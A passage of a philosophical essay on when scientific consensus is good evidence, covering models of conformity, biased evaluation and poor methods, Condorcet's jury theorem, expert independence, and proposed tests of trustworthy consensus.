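When researchers had no wish to conform, 96 per cent of the communities came to agree on B. When *k* was 0.1, everyone used B in only 55 per cent of communities, and everyone used A in 44 per cent. When *k* was 1, all the researchers used the same treatment in 99 per cent of communities, but they all believed in it in only about 16 per cent. Weatherall and O'Connor also gave researchers five treatments to choose from, one of which was better than the rest. With *k* at 0.5, communities settled on the best treatment 19 per cent of the time, about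 as often as if they had chosen at random. Without conformity, they settled on it more than 88 per cent of the time.

These percentages are not estimates for any real field, because nobody has measured *k* for real scientists. The researchers in the model conform only in what they do, while their beliefs follow the evidence they see. The model therefore represents doctors who go along with a practice they doubt better than doctors who lose their doubts in order to fit in. The network in the model also never changes. In *Temporal Network Epistemology*, Michalski, Serwata and colleagues (2022) left out conformity but let the connections between people change over time, and found that this affected both the course and the outcome of learning.

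Conformity can also help. Weatherall and O'Connor mention an earlier model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in which people can share opinions but not data, and following the majority often improves their judgement because it combines independent information. In one version of Weatherall and O'Connor's own model, researchers who all knew each other sometimes ignored their colleagues and tried the treatment they believed in. Strong conformity then improved the results because it kept the community from settling on one treatment too soon. Weatherall and O'Connor conclude that conformity generally does harm, and their results support this for communities that share data. They are more cautious about history, and grant that Semmelweis's colleagues may simply have found his theory implausible.

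### Honest laboratories with poor methods

Researchers can also go wrong together without any wish to conform. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, imagine 100 laboratories whose members never cheat. Only one in ten of the new hypotheses they test is true. Each laboratory has a certain power, the probability of detecting a true hypothesis, and puts a certain effort into avoiding mistakes, on a scale from 1 to 100. Its probability of wrongly confirming a false hypothesis is

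power / (1 + (1 − power) × effort).

A lab with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75 has a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. If its effort falls to 15 and its power stays the same, the rate rises to 20 per cent.

A careful laboratory that tests 1,000 new hypotheses therefore confirms 80 of the 100 true ones and 45 of the 900 false ones, so 36 per cent of its discoveries are false. A careless laboratory with an effort of 15 confirms the same 80 true hypotheses and 180 false ones, so 69 per cent of its discoveries are false. The careless laboratory also works faster, and in the same amount of time it obtains about two and a half times as many positive results. In the model, journals publish every new positive result and no new negative ones.

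In the simulation, an old laboratory occasionally closes, and one that has published a lot founds a new one, which inherits its methods with small random changes. No laboratory lowers its standards in order to get ahead. Effort still falls to about the lowest possible level, because careless laboratories publish more and so found more new ones.

Smaldino and McElreath expected that replication, in which laboratories repeat each other's experiments, might prevent this. They set the original laboratory's penalty for a failed replication at 100 times what it had gained by publishing. Effort still eventually fell to the minimum, even when half of all studies were replications. Some careless laboratories escaped detection by luck, and these published the most.

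In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rewrote the model's program from its published description and found a coding error in the original. Because of the error, a laboratory's inherited tendency to replicate had no effect on what it did. With the error corrected, the laboratories did almost nothing but replications for a while, since replications were certain to be published. But they did them carelessly and eventually went back to careless new research, so the original conclusion survived.

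The model shows that honesty is not enough to protect a field, but it does not show that such selection has damaged any real field. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences. They found that between 1960 and 2011 studies had on average only a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, with no improvement over time, although methodologists had been complaining about low power since 1962. This fits their explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that large studies are expensive. They admit that hiring committees often consider the quality of a candidate's work, which the model leaves out. Reforms might also help, as Smaldino and two colleagues argue in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (2019).

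A field can publish mistakes without reaching a consensus on them, because its members may distrust each other's results. The danger of a false consensus is greatest when most laboratories have inherited the same poor method, because they can then confirm one another's errors, and everyone will sincerely believe that the evidence is good.

### When evaluators favour their own

The economists Akerlof and Michaillat (2018) model tenure decisions in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*. In their model, some senior scientists hold a better paradigm and others a worse one, though nobody knows which is which. The senior scientists train students, who adopt their teacher's paradigm and never change it. A randomly chosen senior scientist then decides whether each student gets tenure, and is biased towards students who share his paradigm.

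Suppose an unbiased evaluator would give tenure to 60 per cent of the candidates with the better paradigm, whose research is usually better, and to 50 per cent of the others, and that bias changes evaluators' error rates by a fifth. Candidates with the better paradigm then get tenure 68 per cent of the time if their evaluator shares their paradigm and 52 per cent of the time if not. Candidates with the worse paradigm get it 60 and 40 per cent of the time.

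If only one senior scientist in ten holds the better paradigm, most candidates face an evaluator who holds the worse one. On average, 54 per cent of candidates with the better paradigm get tenure, compared with 58 per cent of those with the worse one. The share of scientists who hold the better paradigm falls, so candidates who hold it meet even fewer sympathetic evaluators, and the paradigm eventually disappears.

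Akerlof and Michaillat derive the point at which this happens. Let α be the probability that an unbiased evaluator rejects a candidate with the better paradigm, β the probability that he accepts one with the worse paradigm, and ε the strength of the bias. The better paradigm dies out if the share of senior scientists who hold it is below

½ × [1 − (1 − α − β) / ((α + β) × ε)].

In the example α is 0.4, β is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, so the threshold is about 22 per cent. If equally biased evaluators had a better test and accepted only 30 per cent of the candidates with the worse paradigm, the formula would give a negative number, so the better paradigm would win from any starting point. Without bias the better paradigm always wins, but more slowly if the tests are weak.

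The model also covers professions that have good tests and ignore them. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis found that pneumonia patients whose doctors bled them early died 76 per cent more often than those whose doctors waited. Yet William Osler's influential textbook still recommended a form of bloodletting in 1942. In 1961 the American surgeon George Crile published evidence that removing the breast together with much of the surrounding tissue saved no more lives than smaller operations. Surgeons still used the larger operation in 86 per cent of breast cancer surgery in 1968, and a large trial confirmed Crile's finding only in 1981. Akerlof and Michaillat explain that young surgeons earned promotion by performing the operation well, whatever the evidence about its value.

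Akerlof and Michaillat chose these cases because an inferior view had lasted a long time, so the cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. The assumption that nobody ever changes paradigm is too pessimistic. Many doctors who had blamed acid for ulcers later accepted the bacterial explanation. Evaluators who favour their own side may also not be prejudiced, since someone who believes that a paradigm is false has a reason to expect less from research based on it. In the model, though, such a sincere judgement does just as much damage as prejudice.

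Excluding dissenters is not always a fault. Akerlof and Michaillat approve of Kuhn's remark that Priestley, who defended phlogiston to the end, "ceased to be a scientist", because by then chemists had strong tests against phlogiston. The surgeons who excluded critics of their operation, by contrast, did so against the evidence.

### Stanford on professional conservatism

Stanford has used the organisation of science to strengthen his case that scientists overlook good alternatives to accepted theories. Some realists had replied that scientific communities are now much better at finding alternatives than they were in Darwin's time. In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015), Stanford argues that the greatest changes in the organisation of science, which he identifies as its growth as a profession, peer review and the very large projects known as Big Science, have made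 unorthodox theorising steadily harder. Darwin lived on private means and could spend decades on whatever theory he liked. Most scientists today need a salary and grants, which they get by persuading established researchers that a project is likely to succeed, and those researchers naturally judge this by the theories they already accept.

Independence did not help Darwin as much as this comparison suggests, since he is also Stanford's example of a scientist who overlooked a good alternative. There are also far more scientists now, and many thousands of them may come up with more alternatives than a few gentlemen did, even if each is more cautious. Stanford's argument shows at most that any one scientist is less free to pursue an unorthodox idea. It would take a historical comparison to show that fewer such ideas get a hearing.

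Bedessem (2019), in *Two conceptions of the sources of conservatism in scientific research*, raises the possibility that some conservatism is also inherent in research itself. Anyone who builds on earlier results will tend to pursue the questions those results raise, even without pressure from a grant committee. If so, removing professional pressures would make science less conservative, but perhaps not by much.

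Stanford also suggests that scientific realists should not mind theoretical conservatism, but they have as much reason to worry about it as Stanford does, and probably more. Dellsén, in *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?*, describes it as tempting to argue that if our best theories are roughly true, radically different ones are probably false, so there is little reason to encourage anyone to look for them. But realists believe current theories partly because they have beaten their rivals. A hard search that finds no rival is evidence for a theory, but if a profession discourages the search, the absence of rivals is hardly evidence at all, even when the theory is true.

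### How ambition can help

Professional rewards can also improve a community's chances of finding the truth. Kitcher argued this in "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990) with a model in which scientists seeking the structure of an important molecule choose between two methods. Each method is more likely to succeed if more people use it, but each additional person helps less than the one before.

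The following table uses invented figures to show how the argument works. Ten chemists choose between methods A and B, and one method's success doesn't depend on the other's. If a method succeeds, its users are equally likely to win a prize for it.

| Chemists using A | Chemists using B | Chance that A succeeds | Chance that B succeeds | Chance that at least one succeeds | Each A user's chance of a prize | Each B user's chance of a prize |
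|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 60% | – | 60% | 6.0% | – |
| 9 | 1 | 59% | 15% | 65% | 6.6% | 15.0% |
| 8 | 2 | 57% | 20% | 66% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| 7 | 3 | 53% | 24% | 64% | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| 6 | 4 | 48% | 25% | 61% | 8.0% | 6.3% |

If each chemist cares only about the truth and therefore uses the method most likely to reveal it, all ten choose A, and the community has a 60 per cent chance of finding the structure. If each cares only about the prize, a chemist using A can raise her chance of winning from 6 to 15 per cent by being the only one to switch to B. Others will follow her until three are using B, because a fourth would lower his own chance from 7.6 to 6.3 per cent by switching. With seven chemists using A and three using B, the community's chance is 64 per cent. The chemists who want the prize therefore do better as a community than those who want the truth, although the best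 division is eight using A and two using B.

The comparison is a little unfair to people who love the truth. If the ten wanted the community to find the structure and did not mind which of them found it, they could agree to send two people to work on B and would do better than the prize-seekers. But they would have to coordinate, and somebody would have to volunteer for the method that will probably fail. Kitcher argues that a reward can bring about much the same division without anyone planning it.

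The model assumes that the chemists know roughly how promising each method is and how many people are using it, which is seldom true in practice. It also assumes that the prize goes only to those who get the structure right. This is the main difference from Smaldino and McElreath's model, where ambition does harm rather than good because laboratories gain by publishing positive results whether or not they are true. Even a well-designed prize will do little good if the chemists care strongly about using the same method as their colleagues, as the researchers in Weatherall and O'Connor's model do.

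### Seeking the truth and tracking it

A researcher is truth-seeking about a claim if she wants to find out whether it is true. The process by which people come to agree on a claim is truth-tracking if they would probably not have agreed on it had it been false.

The laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's model seek the truth, but their methods come to confirm most of the false hypotheses they test. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, evaluators are biased towards their own side, yet the profession still ends up with the better paradigm if the tests are strong. The race to find the structure of TRF was similar. Guillemin and Schally badly wanted to be first, but a wrong structure would have been unlikely to last, because each group had good reason to look for mistakes in the other's work and both had to compare their synthetic compounds with the natural substance.

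Evidence about motives is therefore weaker than both sides of the debate tend to assume. A critic who shows that scientists wanted money or fame has not shown that their consensus is unreliable, unless he also shows that they could have gained either while being wrong. Scientists can't answer him just by insisting that they and their colleagues are sincere, even though they very likely are.

The distinction also applies to individual claims. The same panel of geneticists, with the same mixture of motives, could track the truth about whether radiation causes mutations but not about how much radiation is tolerable. Experiments on fruit flies and mice could have shown the geneticists that they were wrong about mutations, but no experiment could have shown them that 10 roentgens was the wrong limit, so their agreement on that number has to be explained in some other way.

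## When agreement is evidence: independence and sensitivity

Agreement supports a claim only to the extent that the agreement would have been less likely if the claim were false. Bayes's theorem gives the exact relation, which is easiest to use with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false.

odds after learning of the consensus = odds before × (chance of consensus if the claim is true / chance of consensus if it is false)

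Suppose someone initially thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. If the claim is true, there is an 80 per cent chance that researchers will come to agree on it. If it is false, there is a 5 per cent chance. The ratio of these two chances is 16, so a consensus raises the odds from even to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 per cent. Now suppose career pressure raises the chance of agreement on a false claim to 70 per cent. The ratio falls to about 1.14, and the same consensus raises the probability only to about 53 per cent. An outsider who read the field's textbooks would see no difference between the two cases.

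How strongly a consensus supports a claim depends only on the ratio between the chance that it would form if the claim were true and the chance that it would form if the claim were false. A consensus with chances of 8 and 0.5 per cent is just as good evidence as one with chances of 80 and 5 per cent, because both ratios are 16 to 1. So a consensus is not weaker evidence just because the researchers could easily have failed to reach it.

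An outsider usually doesn't know how much pressure a field is under, and even a moderate suspicion of strong pressure makes consensus much weaker evidence. If he thinks one field in four is under strong pressure, he will put the chance of agreement on a false claim at about 21 per cent, and a consensus will raise his confidence in the claim from 50 to 79 per cent instead of 94.

Real interests can have effects of this size. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites a comparison by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38 per cent of the time, but those sponsored by drug companies did so only 5 per cent of the time. Suppose half the drugs in each group deserved an unfavourable conclusion. Then at least 90 per cent of the bad drugs in the company group did not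 receive one, and a drug in that group that did not receive one had at most a 53 per cent chance of being good. In the non-profit group, that chance was at most 81 per cent. The companies may have sponsored mainly promising drugs, in which case most of their favourable studies were right. But they would have been right because the companies had chosen good drugs, and the studies would have added little evidence.

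### Condorcet's jury theorem

Most people would trust a hundred experts who agree more than they would trust one. In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet found conditions that justify this, at least when a group decides a yes-or-no question by majority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), his theorem assumes that all the judges are equally likely to be right, with a chance above one half, and that whether one is right is independent of whether the others are. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100 per cent.

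Suppose each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. With three judges, all three are right 22 per cent of the time and exactly two are right 43 per cent of the time, so the majority is right 65 per cent of the time. A majority of 11 judges is right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. Adding judges helps for the same reason that a coin slightly biased towards heads is more likely to land mostly heads in a long series of tosses than in a short one.

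Judges who are barely better than chance need much larger groups to reach the same reliability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, a majority passes 80 per cent reliability with 17 judges if each is right 60 per cent of the time, but only with 1,771 if each is right 51 per cent of the time. If each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, larger groups do worse. When each is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 is wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

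If all the judges follow one leader, the majority is right only when the leader is, which is 60 per cent of the time, whatever the size of the group. Partial copying does almost as much harm. If each of the others copies the leader half the time and otherwise judges independently, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 62 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 60 per cent. When the leader is wrong, each of the others has only a 30 per cent chance of being right, so the majority in a large group is almost always wrong too.

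Unanimity among independent judges is very strong evidence. If each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, whether a claim is true or false, each acceptance multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 60/40, or 1.5. Acceptance by eleven independent judges multiplies the odds by 1.5 eleven times, raising the probability from 50 per cent to about 99 per cent. If all eleven follow a leader, their agreement multiplies the odds only once, raising the probability to 60 per cent.

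### Independence among people who work together

Scientists are never as independent as Condorcet's judges. They learn from the same textbooks, use similar instruments and rely on results they haven't checked. Even two laboratories that have no contact with each other will probably make the same mistake if a supplier sends both the same contaminated sample.

Complete independence isn't necessary, however. Goldman showed that a second expert's agreement adds evidence to the first expert's opinion if the second is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A guru's disciple who believes whatever the guru believes adds nothing. Someone who agrees with the guru only 80 per cent of the time also adds nothing, if that figure is the same whether the guru is right or wrong.

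A scientist can meet Goldman's condition without doing an experiment. She may listen to a colleague's reasons, think of objections he had missed, and find that the objections fail. Because she would sometimes have caught a mistake if he had made one, her agreement is some evidence that he is right. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, likewise thinks that experts stay independent when they weigh the evidence and arguments that colleagues give them, but lose some independence when they take a colleague's word for the conclusion. He allows them to give their colleagues' opinions weight in their private beliefs. For example, a doctor giving a second opinion should set aside the first doctor's diagnosis, even if she privately gives it some weight.

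Scientists have to rely on one another for much of what they accept. In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller reports Beatty's argument that a consensus on a theory may show only that researchers trust each other's results, not that they have tested the theory rigorously. In that case, the strength of the consensus as evidence depends on whether their trust is justified.

*When experts disagree* (2006), a reply to Goldman, holds that opinions can add evidence even when they aren't independent. One reason to agree is that people choose whom to follow. If ten surgeons defer to a colleague because they have watched her patients recover for years, their deference is evidence that she is a good surgeon, at least for someone who hasn't seen her record.

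### Why shared evidence need not spoil the support

Suppose fifty chemists look at the same mass spectrum and all draw the same conclusion about a molecule. Their agreement makes it very unlikely that the conclusion is due to one chemist's misreading, but it can't rule out that the spectrum itself is misleading, perhaps because the sample was impure.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of Condorcet's theorem that allows for shared evidence. Larger groups are still more reliable, but their reliability approaches the chance that the shared evidence supports the right answer, rather than 100 per cent. If that chance is 95 per cent, adding more chemists can bring the group's reliability close to 95 per cent but not beyond it. Shared evidence therefore limits the support that agreement can give, but the limit is high if the evidence is good.

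The limit was low for doctors in 1970. Asking ten thousand more of them about ulcers would not have helped, because hardly any had looked for bacteria. Unlike a jury, though, scientists can collect new evidence, and they raise the limit most by using methods that fail in different ways. If something in a patient's body spoils a test for a virus, having ten doctors repeat that test does not help.

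Dellsén proves that agreement is better evidence when experts are more independent. He compares two groups whose members are individually equally likely to accept a claim, and he assumes that both groups are equally likely to agree if the claim is true. Members of the more independent group influence each other less, so the group agrees less often overall. Since it agrees as often as the other group when the claim is true, it must agree less often when the claim is false.

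*Value of independence between experts* raises the objection that this assumption includes an unstated substantive claim about how groups reason. That seems right, because independence could also make people less likely to agree on a truth, and Dellsén's proof sets this possibility aside. He does show that his conclusion still holds if the difference in independence is large enough to compensate. The same article offers a better explanation, that a group with more varied critical viewpoints is less likely to accept a hypothesis in error. If people look for different mistakes, they are more likely to find what is wrong with a false claim.

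### How a little dissent can help

Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that, for a layperson, the last few supporters often make a consensus weaker, not stronger as Condorcet's theorem might suggest, because complete agreement is a sign that people may have followed the crowd. His historical example is N-rays, a supposed new radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot announced early in the twentieth century. N-rays do not exist, but several other French physicists then reported observing them too, presumably because of Blondlot's standing.

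Dellsén imagines a layperson who knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory. She thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of groupthink, in which virtually all the other 49 adopted the majority's opinion uncritically. Otherwise, she thinks, each of the 49 judged independently, with a 90 per cent chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. The theory then gets the most support when 95 experts accept it, and acceptance by all 100 supports it only about as much as acceptance by 86.

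To see why, suppose groupthink leads to complete unanimity half the time and to exactly 95 supporters one time in a hundred (these figures are invented).

| Experts who accept the theory | Chance of this if the theory is true | Chance of this if it is false | Probability of the theory, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1% | 0.5% | 68% |
| 95 | 18% | 0.01% | over 99.9% |

Each expert has a 10 per cent chance of judging a theory wrongly, so without groupthink all 49 would accept a true theory only about 0.6 per cent of the time. Although groupthink is rare, it therefore accounts for nearly half of the cases in which the experts are unanimous about a true theory and practically all of those in which they are unanimous about a false one.

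The result depends heavily on how hard the question is. If each expert had a 99.9 per cent chance of recognising a true theory, independent experts would usually be unanimous about it, and unanimity would raise its probability to more than 99 per cent. Dellsén accepts this and exempts claims that nobody would expect experts to get wrong, such as that the earth is roughly spherical or that bacteria cause tuberculosis.

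Dellsén applies the argument to climate change. In 2013 Cook and colleagues examined abstracts from climate science journals and found that 97.1 per cent of those that took a position endorsed the view that human activity is warming the planet. Dellsén thinks this is plausibly better evidence for a layperson than 100 per cent would have been. That is reasonable if the dissenters are under the same pressures as their colleagues, because they then show that people in the field can disagree. But if an industry pays a few researchers to disagree, there may be some dissent even in a field where everyone else conforms.

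Dissent would also become less informative if scientists knew the public was looking for it, because they could arrange for some. At present they are more likely to hide it. According to *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, expecting scientists to be nearly unanimous harms both their deliberation and their openness, as seems to have happened with the geneticists of 1956.

Dellsén's other argument, that disagreement on some questions in a field is a reason to trust agreement on others, also concerns the causes of a consensus. He points out that a consensus by itself fits two explanations equally well. Scientists may have examined the evidence critically, or they may have followed their peers or an authority. He associates the second kind of explanation with Latour and Woolgar, Barnes and Bloor, which is a little unfair to Bloor, who counted the world among the causes of belief. Open disagreement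 on neighbouring questions counts against the idea that scientists simply followed their peers.

### What the calculation assumes about truth

To use Bayes's theorem in this way, we need the probability that scientists would agree on a claim if it were false. If we define truth as actual consensus, that probability is zero, because a claim on which scientists agree can't be false. Every consensus would then make its claim certain, with or without career pressure. Anyone who thinks career pressure should lower our confidence from 94 to 53 per cent therefore already distinguishes the truth of a claim from agreement on it, as realists do.

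Jury theorems rely on the same distinction. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe the theorems' main metaphysical assumption as the existence of an objectively correct alternative. If the majority's decision made an answer correct, the majority would always be right, and it would be pointless to ask how its reliability depends on the number of judges.

This doesn't prove scientific realism, because the calculation only requires the correct answer to be independent of how the group reaches its decision. Peirce could make the same calculation by treating today's agreement as a sign of what inquirers will finally believe, and van Fraassen could make it for claims about observable things. But nobody can consistently define truth as present consensus and also treat that consensus as evidence that might mislead.

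Goldman applies the point to a view Kitcher attributed to Latour and Woolgar, that scientists' beliefs come entirely from negotiation with each other and do not reflect nature. If that were true, scientists would be just as likely to agree on a false hypothesis as on a true one. The fraction in Bayes's theorem would always be 1, and agreement would never be evidence about nature.

### Whose probabilities are they?

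A relativist about justification can accept all this and still question the numbers. Anyone estimating how often scientists agree on falsehoods will rely on what his own community believes about scientists. A trusting community may choose 5 per cent and become almost certain of a claim, while a suspicious one chooses 70 per cent and remains undecided. Neither has miscalculated. Bayes's theorem requires only that a person's probabilities be consistent with one another, and Dellsén admits that it is unclear how to distinguish acceptable sets of probabilities from unacceptable ones.

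The relativist is right that a community makes these estimates, but what they estimate doesn't depend on that community. How often a field agrees on falsehoods depends on things like its experiments and the way it awards jobs, and both communities can be wrong about how often this happens. In his paper on autonomy, Dellsén treats the probabilities that describe how far experts influence one another as objective chances or frequencies, which a rational person's own probabilities should match.

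The relativist will ask how anyone can find out which estimate is closer. One way is to look at track records. Goldman points out that anybody may later be able to answer a question that only experts can answer now. His example is whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Few people could work this out in 2000, but anyone in Santa Fe on the day will be able to see. The trusting community and the suspicious one can both count how many of the astronomers' agreed predictions come true. If nearly all do, nobody can reasonably still believe that astronomers would agree on such predictions whether or not they were true.

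Track records help less with claims that outsiders can never check for themselves, including most claims about unobservable causes. We count the 1970 consensus on ulcers as a mistake because we trust a later consensus, so our estimate of how often doctors agree on falsehoods depends partly on trusting doctors. Patients could at least tell whether their ulcers came back, but a theory about the first moments of the universe has few consequences that an outsider could notice. Two communities that disagree about how far to trust cosmologists may also disagree about whether astronomers' success with eclipses is relevant, and they may have no other record to consult.

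## Proposed tests for a consensus that can be trusted

Someone with no track record to consult could try to judge a field's evidence himself, but he will seldom succeed because he lacks the training, and even specialists don't have time to review everything their colleagues have found. He could ask whether the researchers followed the scientific method, but methods differ between fields, and it takes an expert to tell whether one was used properly. Miller (2024), in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, therefore recommends also looking at features of the agreement itself, such as who agrees and on what kinds of evidence. Philosophers and historians have drawn up several lists of such features and disagree about which ones matter.

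### The people who agree

Tucker's *Our Knowledge of the Past* (2004) is mainly about historians, but his test applies equally well to scientists. He thinks agreement is a sign of knowledge if the people who agree are uncoerced, varied and numerous enough. He compares this to a controlled experiment. If the patients who recover have nothing in common except the drug they took, the drug probably cured them. Similarly, if the people who accept a theory do not share an employer, an ideology or anything else that would lead them to accept it, they probably accept it because they know it is true.

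The group has to be large because small groups are rarely varied enough. Tucker imagines four scientists who agree, but who are a professor, her assistant, her former student and a junior colleague who needs her vote to get tenure. He thinks hundreds of people in different places and institutions are usually enough. If only a handful of experts understand a question, they may well know the answer, but an outsider can't infer this from their agreement and has to follow their reasoning. This was the case when two rival laboratories agreed on the structure of TRF.

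Godfrey (2025), in *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus*, recommends Tucker's conditions to outsiders as a rule of thumb and quotes him on dissenters. Tucker allows some dissent, provided the dissenters are so alike that a shared bias explains their view. For example, people who accept Darwinian evolution include followers of many religions and of none, while those who prefer creationism are almost all American Protestants who read the Bible literally.

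The American philosopher Miriam Solomon objected that people with quite different interests have often ended up on the same side by accident in the history of science. Tucker finds such coincidences improbable. Suppose a field contains five groups, each with a different bias that has a 50 per cent chance of leading it to accept a certain false theory. The chance that all five accept the theory is only about 3 per cent. It rises to 59 per cent if each bias has a 90 per cent chance of leading its group to accept the theory, but Tucker thinks biases are rarely so strong.

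Miller sides with Solomon, pointing out that wide agreement is much easier to produce than complete agreement. If each of 100 researchers independently has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a view, there is only a 0.6 per cent chance that all of them will accept it, but a 99 per cent chance that at least 90 will. He also gives the consensus that bacteria did not cause ulcers as an example of unrelated influences working together. An influential 1954 study by Palmer seemed to refute the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from treating ulcers for years than they would from curing them.

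Only one of these three influences, the companies' interest, is a bias. Doctors who trusted Palmer or the physiologists had a reason for their belief, although it misled them. The example therefore doesn't show that unrelated biases often coincide. It does raise a different problem for Tucker, because his conditions exclude shared interests but not shared misleading evidence, and doctors in many countries agreed about ulcers without anyone coercing them.

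### The evidence behind the agreement

One of the three parts of Miller's own test concerns the evidence. Researchers should have used several different methods whose results all seem to support the same conclusion, and they should not have ignored or suppressed contrary evidence. For instance, a pattern that appears under several types of microscope is unlikely to be caused by a fault in any one of them. The consensus on ulcers arguably fails this condition, because bacteria had been reported in the stomach since the nineteenth century. In 1970, though, most doctors would have said that Palmer had answered those reports.

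Miller's test also requires that the researchers share basic standards and mean the same thing by their words. Delegates to a 1994 United Nations conference on population in Cairo reached a consensus partly by leaving terms such as "reproductive rights" open to interpretation, so their agreement was not a sign of shared knowledge. Physicists who interpret quantum mechanics in different ways all use the same mathematics but disagree about what it describes. Miller thinks that their consensus covers only what the mathematics implies about observable results. This matters to realists because scientists who use the same equations may agree about much less than they seem to.

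The American historian of science Naomi Oreskes (2007) considered only the evidence. She listed five marks of a good theory: many observations support it, its predictions have come true, it has survived attempts to refute it, different kinds of evidence agree on it, and it explains what it is supposed to explain. She argued that the theory that human activity is warming the planet has all five, so the consensus on it rests on knowledge.

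Miller objects that if most climate scientists rejected this theory and the evidence stayed the same, the theory would be just as credible by Oreskes's marks. The consensus itself therefore adds nothing to the theory's credibility. This is a problem for a test meant for outsiders, who look to the consensus because they can't tell whether the theory has the marks. An account of evidence doesn't have this problem, since a well-supported theory is well supported whoever accepts it.

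Solomon's test, from her 2001 book *Social Empiricism*, is much stricter. She distinguishes between influences that draw scientists to a theory because of its empirical success and all other influences, such as ideology or pride. She thinks scientists should divide their efforts among rival theories roughly in proportion to the theories' success, so a consensus is warranted only if one theory has all the success. The philosophers Alison Wylie and Helen Longino criticised her for not explaining how scientists could achieve this division, since the pressures that spoil discussion would also spoil the division.

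Her condition also excludes some very good agreements. The phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble each other by supposing they all contain phlogiston, and Lavoisier's chemistry had no comparable explanation. Read strictly, her condition implies that chemists were not warranted in agreeing on oxygen by 1800. Solomon could reply that a few of them should have kept working on phlogiston. That may be good advice about research, but an outsider who used her condition as a test would have distrusted the chemists when they were right.

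### Tobacco money and the dispute over diversity

Miller also requires that the people who agree be socially diverse. To defend this, he imagines scientists agreeing that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Surveys of disease find no significant connection, chemists report that smoke becomes less harmful in the open air, and the studies do not seem to share any doubtful assumption. Then it emerges that tobacco companies paid for all the studies. Miller thinks that knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the agreement, although the published evidence has not changed. To trust the agreement, he would want to see that publicly funded researchers also accept the claim, and that both smokers and non-smokers do.

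Real reviews of passive smoking support his point. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 review articles on the subject. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

Diversity can also expose influences that nobody suspects. Miller cites the anthropologist Emily Martin, who argued that biologists had overlooked the egg's active part in fertilisation because they pictured eggs as passive and sperm as active, as in a fairy tale.

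Stegenga (2014), in *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences*, thinks that when experts meet to settle a question by combining many kinds of evidence, how they treat the evidence matters more than who attends. He wants them to include all the available evidence, assess it in several respects, such as quality and relevance, and narrow the range of opinion. Narrowing is worthless without the other two, because a meeting could achieve it by simply adopting one member's opinion.

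Stegenga grants that varied participants usually help a meeting include and assess evidence, but they can also get in the way. In 2006 Canada's public health agency held a meeting about whether influenza spreads mainly by touch or through the air. Some infectious-disease physicians there called the available evidence unconvincing because it did not come from randomised trials, so inviting their discipline made it harder to include all the evidence. Meetings about AIDS would not reach agreement if people who deny that HIV causes it took part. He concludes that a meeting should be only as diverse as it needs to be to include and assess the evidence.

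Stegenga and Miller are mostly advising different people. Stegenga's criteria tell participants, who have access to the evidence, to look for bias in it. Miller's outsider can't do this and needs to know whether anyone without tobacco money has. Stegenga's examples also concern people who reject a field's methods, whereas Miller's case only requires researchers who use the same methods and have different sponsors. Miller now accepts that diversity has drawbacks. People from different communities may misunderstand each other's terms, or differ in how sure they must be before they report something.

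### How the researchers argued

Longino, whose *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) is the most influential account of this kind, looks at how a community deals with criticism. She thinks that scientists interpret data using background assumptions, some biased, and that people rarely notice their own, but critics with different assumptions can point them out. She therefore requires a community to have public forums for criticism, respond to that criticism, have publicly recognised standards for judging theories, and treat its members as intellectual equals, apart from differences in ability and relevant expertise.

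Goldman objected that these norms are either too easy or too hard to satisfy. Creationists could start their own peer-reviewed journals and criticise one another in them. If that satisfies the norms, creationists count as having knowledge. If the norms also require them to answer outsiders, then biologists who ignore creationists fail too. Solomon and Alan Richardson added that scientists have often succeeded without following such norms, and that a community can follow them without anyone raising the criticism that matters.

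Longino replied that creationists would fail, because her norms require a full variety of perspectives, all of which the community treats as capable of posing a serious challenge. Miller objects that this may be true of an ideal community but does not help with real ones. He imagines two communities that follow Longino's norms equally well. In one, somebody thinks of a better theory and everyone adopts it, while in the other nobody thinks of it and they keep the old theory. If following the norms is enough for knowledge, both communities have knowledge, even though their theories contradict each other.

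This is the relativism that naturalistic realists want to avoid, so Miller distinguishes what a community's standards require from what the situation requires. Nineteenth-century physicists who experimented with cathode rays did everything their colleagues expected. But they did not control for X-rays, which nobody had discovered yet, so Miller holds that their conclusions, even when true, lacked the justification needed for knowledge. Feminist philosophers have objected that talk of an objective standpoint often disguises the standpoint of powerful people. Miller answers that nobody occupies an objective standpoint, and that the distinction is a reminder that our best standards may not be good enough. Miller's answer seems right, and it leaves Longino's norms a useful role as fallible signs that a consensus can be trusted.

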